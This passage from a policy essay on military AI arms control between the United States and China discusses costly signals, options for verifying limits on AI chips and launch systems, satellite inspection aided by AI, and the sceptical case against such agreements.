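Colby told an audience in Washington on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". Like the Shenzhen declaration, this statement required no sacrifice, so it gives a Chinese official little reason to change his view of American intentions. Colby also said that Washington insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, which two rivals cannot both have.

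A costly signal is a step that a security-seeking state would be willing to take and an expansionist state would not. The cost alone does not make it convincing. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a security-seeking state and 25 to an expansionist one, which could take advantage of the trust. If a gesture costs either of them 15, only the expansionist state will make it. Now suppose that the gesture is to scrap equipment for an invasion, which costs the security-seeking state 5 and the expansionist one 40. Only the security-seeking state will do that. In general, if $b$ is the value of being trusted and $c$ the cost of the signal, the signal separates the two kinds of state when

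$$c_{\text{security}} < b_{\text{security}} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{expansionist}} > b_{\text{expansionist}}.$$

In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev paused Soviet nuclear testing, but American officials dismissed the gesture because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under attack. This second gesture was much more convincing because an army that meant to invade West Germany would have needed those units. Some members of the new Bush administration still doubted him for months.

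States can also trade such steps without a treaty. In September 1991 George H.W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from navy ships. Gorbachev answered with similar measures eight days later. The pledges included no inspections, however, and the United States later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

A signal about military AI has to be visible, which rules out most promises about software. The United States could, for example, adapt Jervis's idea about anti-submarine weapons and keep its submarine-hunting drones out of the waters where China's missile submarines patrol. This would hinder a state planning a disarming strike far more than one that wanted only to retaliate. China could watch for the drones with its own ships and seabed sensors, and respond if it found any.

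The United States would still give up a useful defense, since the same drones could protect its ships and Taiwan's from Chinese attack submarines. American admirals would also point out that China might use the protected waters to hide other things. A smaller first step, such as keeping the drones away from one submarine base, would limit the loss if China did not reciprocate.

Costly signals bear on two of the argument's weakest points, whether rivals can tell defensive AI from offensive AI and whether they want only security. But if a state is both frightened and ambitious, one signal can reveal little about how strong each motive is.

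### What inspectors could check

Verified limits would go furthest towards replacing what the lapsed treaties supplied, but they are also the hardest to design. Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear verification relies on physical measurement. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so they measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. AI has no equivalent, and the methods researchers are developing to work out what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

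Inspectors could still check things around the software:

| What they would check | How | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | Sales records, electricity use, satellite images, visits | Small programs, and chips outside the count |
| Drones, sensors and interceptors | Satellite images, ships and radars | What the software on board can do |
| Test records | Reading the records and repeating some tests | Tests left out of the records, and later changes to the software |
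| Separation of AI from launch systems | Visits to launch posts to examine the equipment | Advice that reaches leaders by another route |

Researchers have focused most on computing hardware. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of these technologies do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

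The accounting would have to be very accurate. If a country had 5 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, 100,000 would be missing. That is as many as xAI's Colossus, one of the world's largest AI computers, had when it opened in 2024. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 140 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would use less than 3 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre, though training a single large model across them would be harder.

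Hardware limits would mainly address the fear of a decisive lead, because the largest models need the most chips. They would do little about software that finds mobile launchers. An army could probably train such software on a few hundred chips and copy it to any number of drones.

#### Keeping AI away from the launch order

Inspectors could more easily confirm that a computer in a launch post is too simple to run modern AI than find out what a modern computer is doing. Until 2019, for example, the American nuclear force used a message system that ran on eight-inch floppy disks. But a nuclear power would be very reluctant to let a rival examine its launch equipment, since the visit might show the rival how to disable it.

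Cooperation on nuclear safety has met the same difficulty. Hatz describes a study in which Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to share safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that simple ideas are fairly easy to share, but sharing complex technology requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. By that reasoning, two governments could exchange principles for testing decision-support systems long before they could exchange test results.

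Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that states should start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. Governments could say which military functions they use AI for and invite foreign observers to exercises. One reason to act quickly is that a treaty may take years to negotiate, and AI can change completely in that time. Unlike in the nuclear age, private companies lead AI development, so governments would have to control their own companies before they could promise anything about them.

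#### AI as an inspector

AI could also help restore some of the nuclear information lost with New START. In 2025, Matt Korda and Igor Morić of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that countries cooperate to replace some on-site inspections with satellite imagery, for example by opening a silo at an agreed time as a satellite passes over. AI software could sort through the images and flag changes for analysts to examine.

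The same pictures could help an attacker, but old ones would help less. A launcher that drives at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 960 km after a day, an area of about 2.9 million square kilometres, which is larger than Argentina. Day-old pictures would therefore be almost useless for targeting mobile missiles, but nearly as good as new ones for counting them. Sharing only old pictures would not make launchers safer, because governments would keep their own fresh ones for other purposes, but the inspections would be no more dangerous than the spying that already goes on.

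Software would also report many violations that had not happened. If it checked 20,000 pictures a month and wrongly reported a violation in one of every 1,000, it would produce 20 false reports a month, while real violations might occur once a year. The two sides would need people to check the reports and a private forum for discussing the doubtful ones, as they had under New START.

### The case against AI arms control

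The strongest recent attack on all such agreements is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey. They also think China gains if everyone slows down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign, and that neither computing time nor talent can be inspected. (They note that the language model Claude largely wrote the section containing this part of the argument.) They recommend that the United States deny China the inputs to AI and develop AI as fast as it can.

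Soviet history partly supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. But under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors watching, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. When it broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, American satellites found the radar, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. It cheated most where other countries could not check, and military AI is closer to biology in this respect because the same laboratory can serve peaceful and military purposes. The comparison therefore supports the sceptics on software, but it supports their opponents on large data centres, which are easier to see.

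Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would also need much of the verification they consider impossible. To deny China computing power, the United States would have to track chips, cloud services and "the chips already in the wild", including those smuggled through third countries. They admit that enforcement is poor today. But if it can be improved enough to keep chips out of China, it can probably be improved enough to help verify an agreement on chips.

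Whether the leader would give up the most depends on the limit. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 20, a cap of 20 each would make the United States give up 80 and China none. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, and China would reject it. Hatz reports the view that the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it would have cemented American dominance. Neither country would lose much from a ban on AI that issues launch orders, since neither claims to want such AI.

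Hatz also summarises the argument that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to reach an agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. That would be a reason to keep talking, even if the talks produce no limits for years.

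The sceptics are right that an agreement based on trust alone would favour the less scrupulous side. Their alternative, trying to stay ahead without an agreement, is less convincing. By the estimates they cite, the United States could lose half of its advantage in chips and chipmaking tools within five to ten years, even with good controls. It might then face a China with its own supply of chips and no agreed limits. If the American bargaining position is strongest now, that is a reason to negotiate now as well as to stay ahead.
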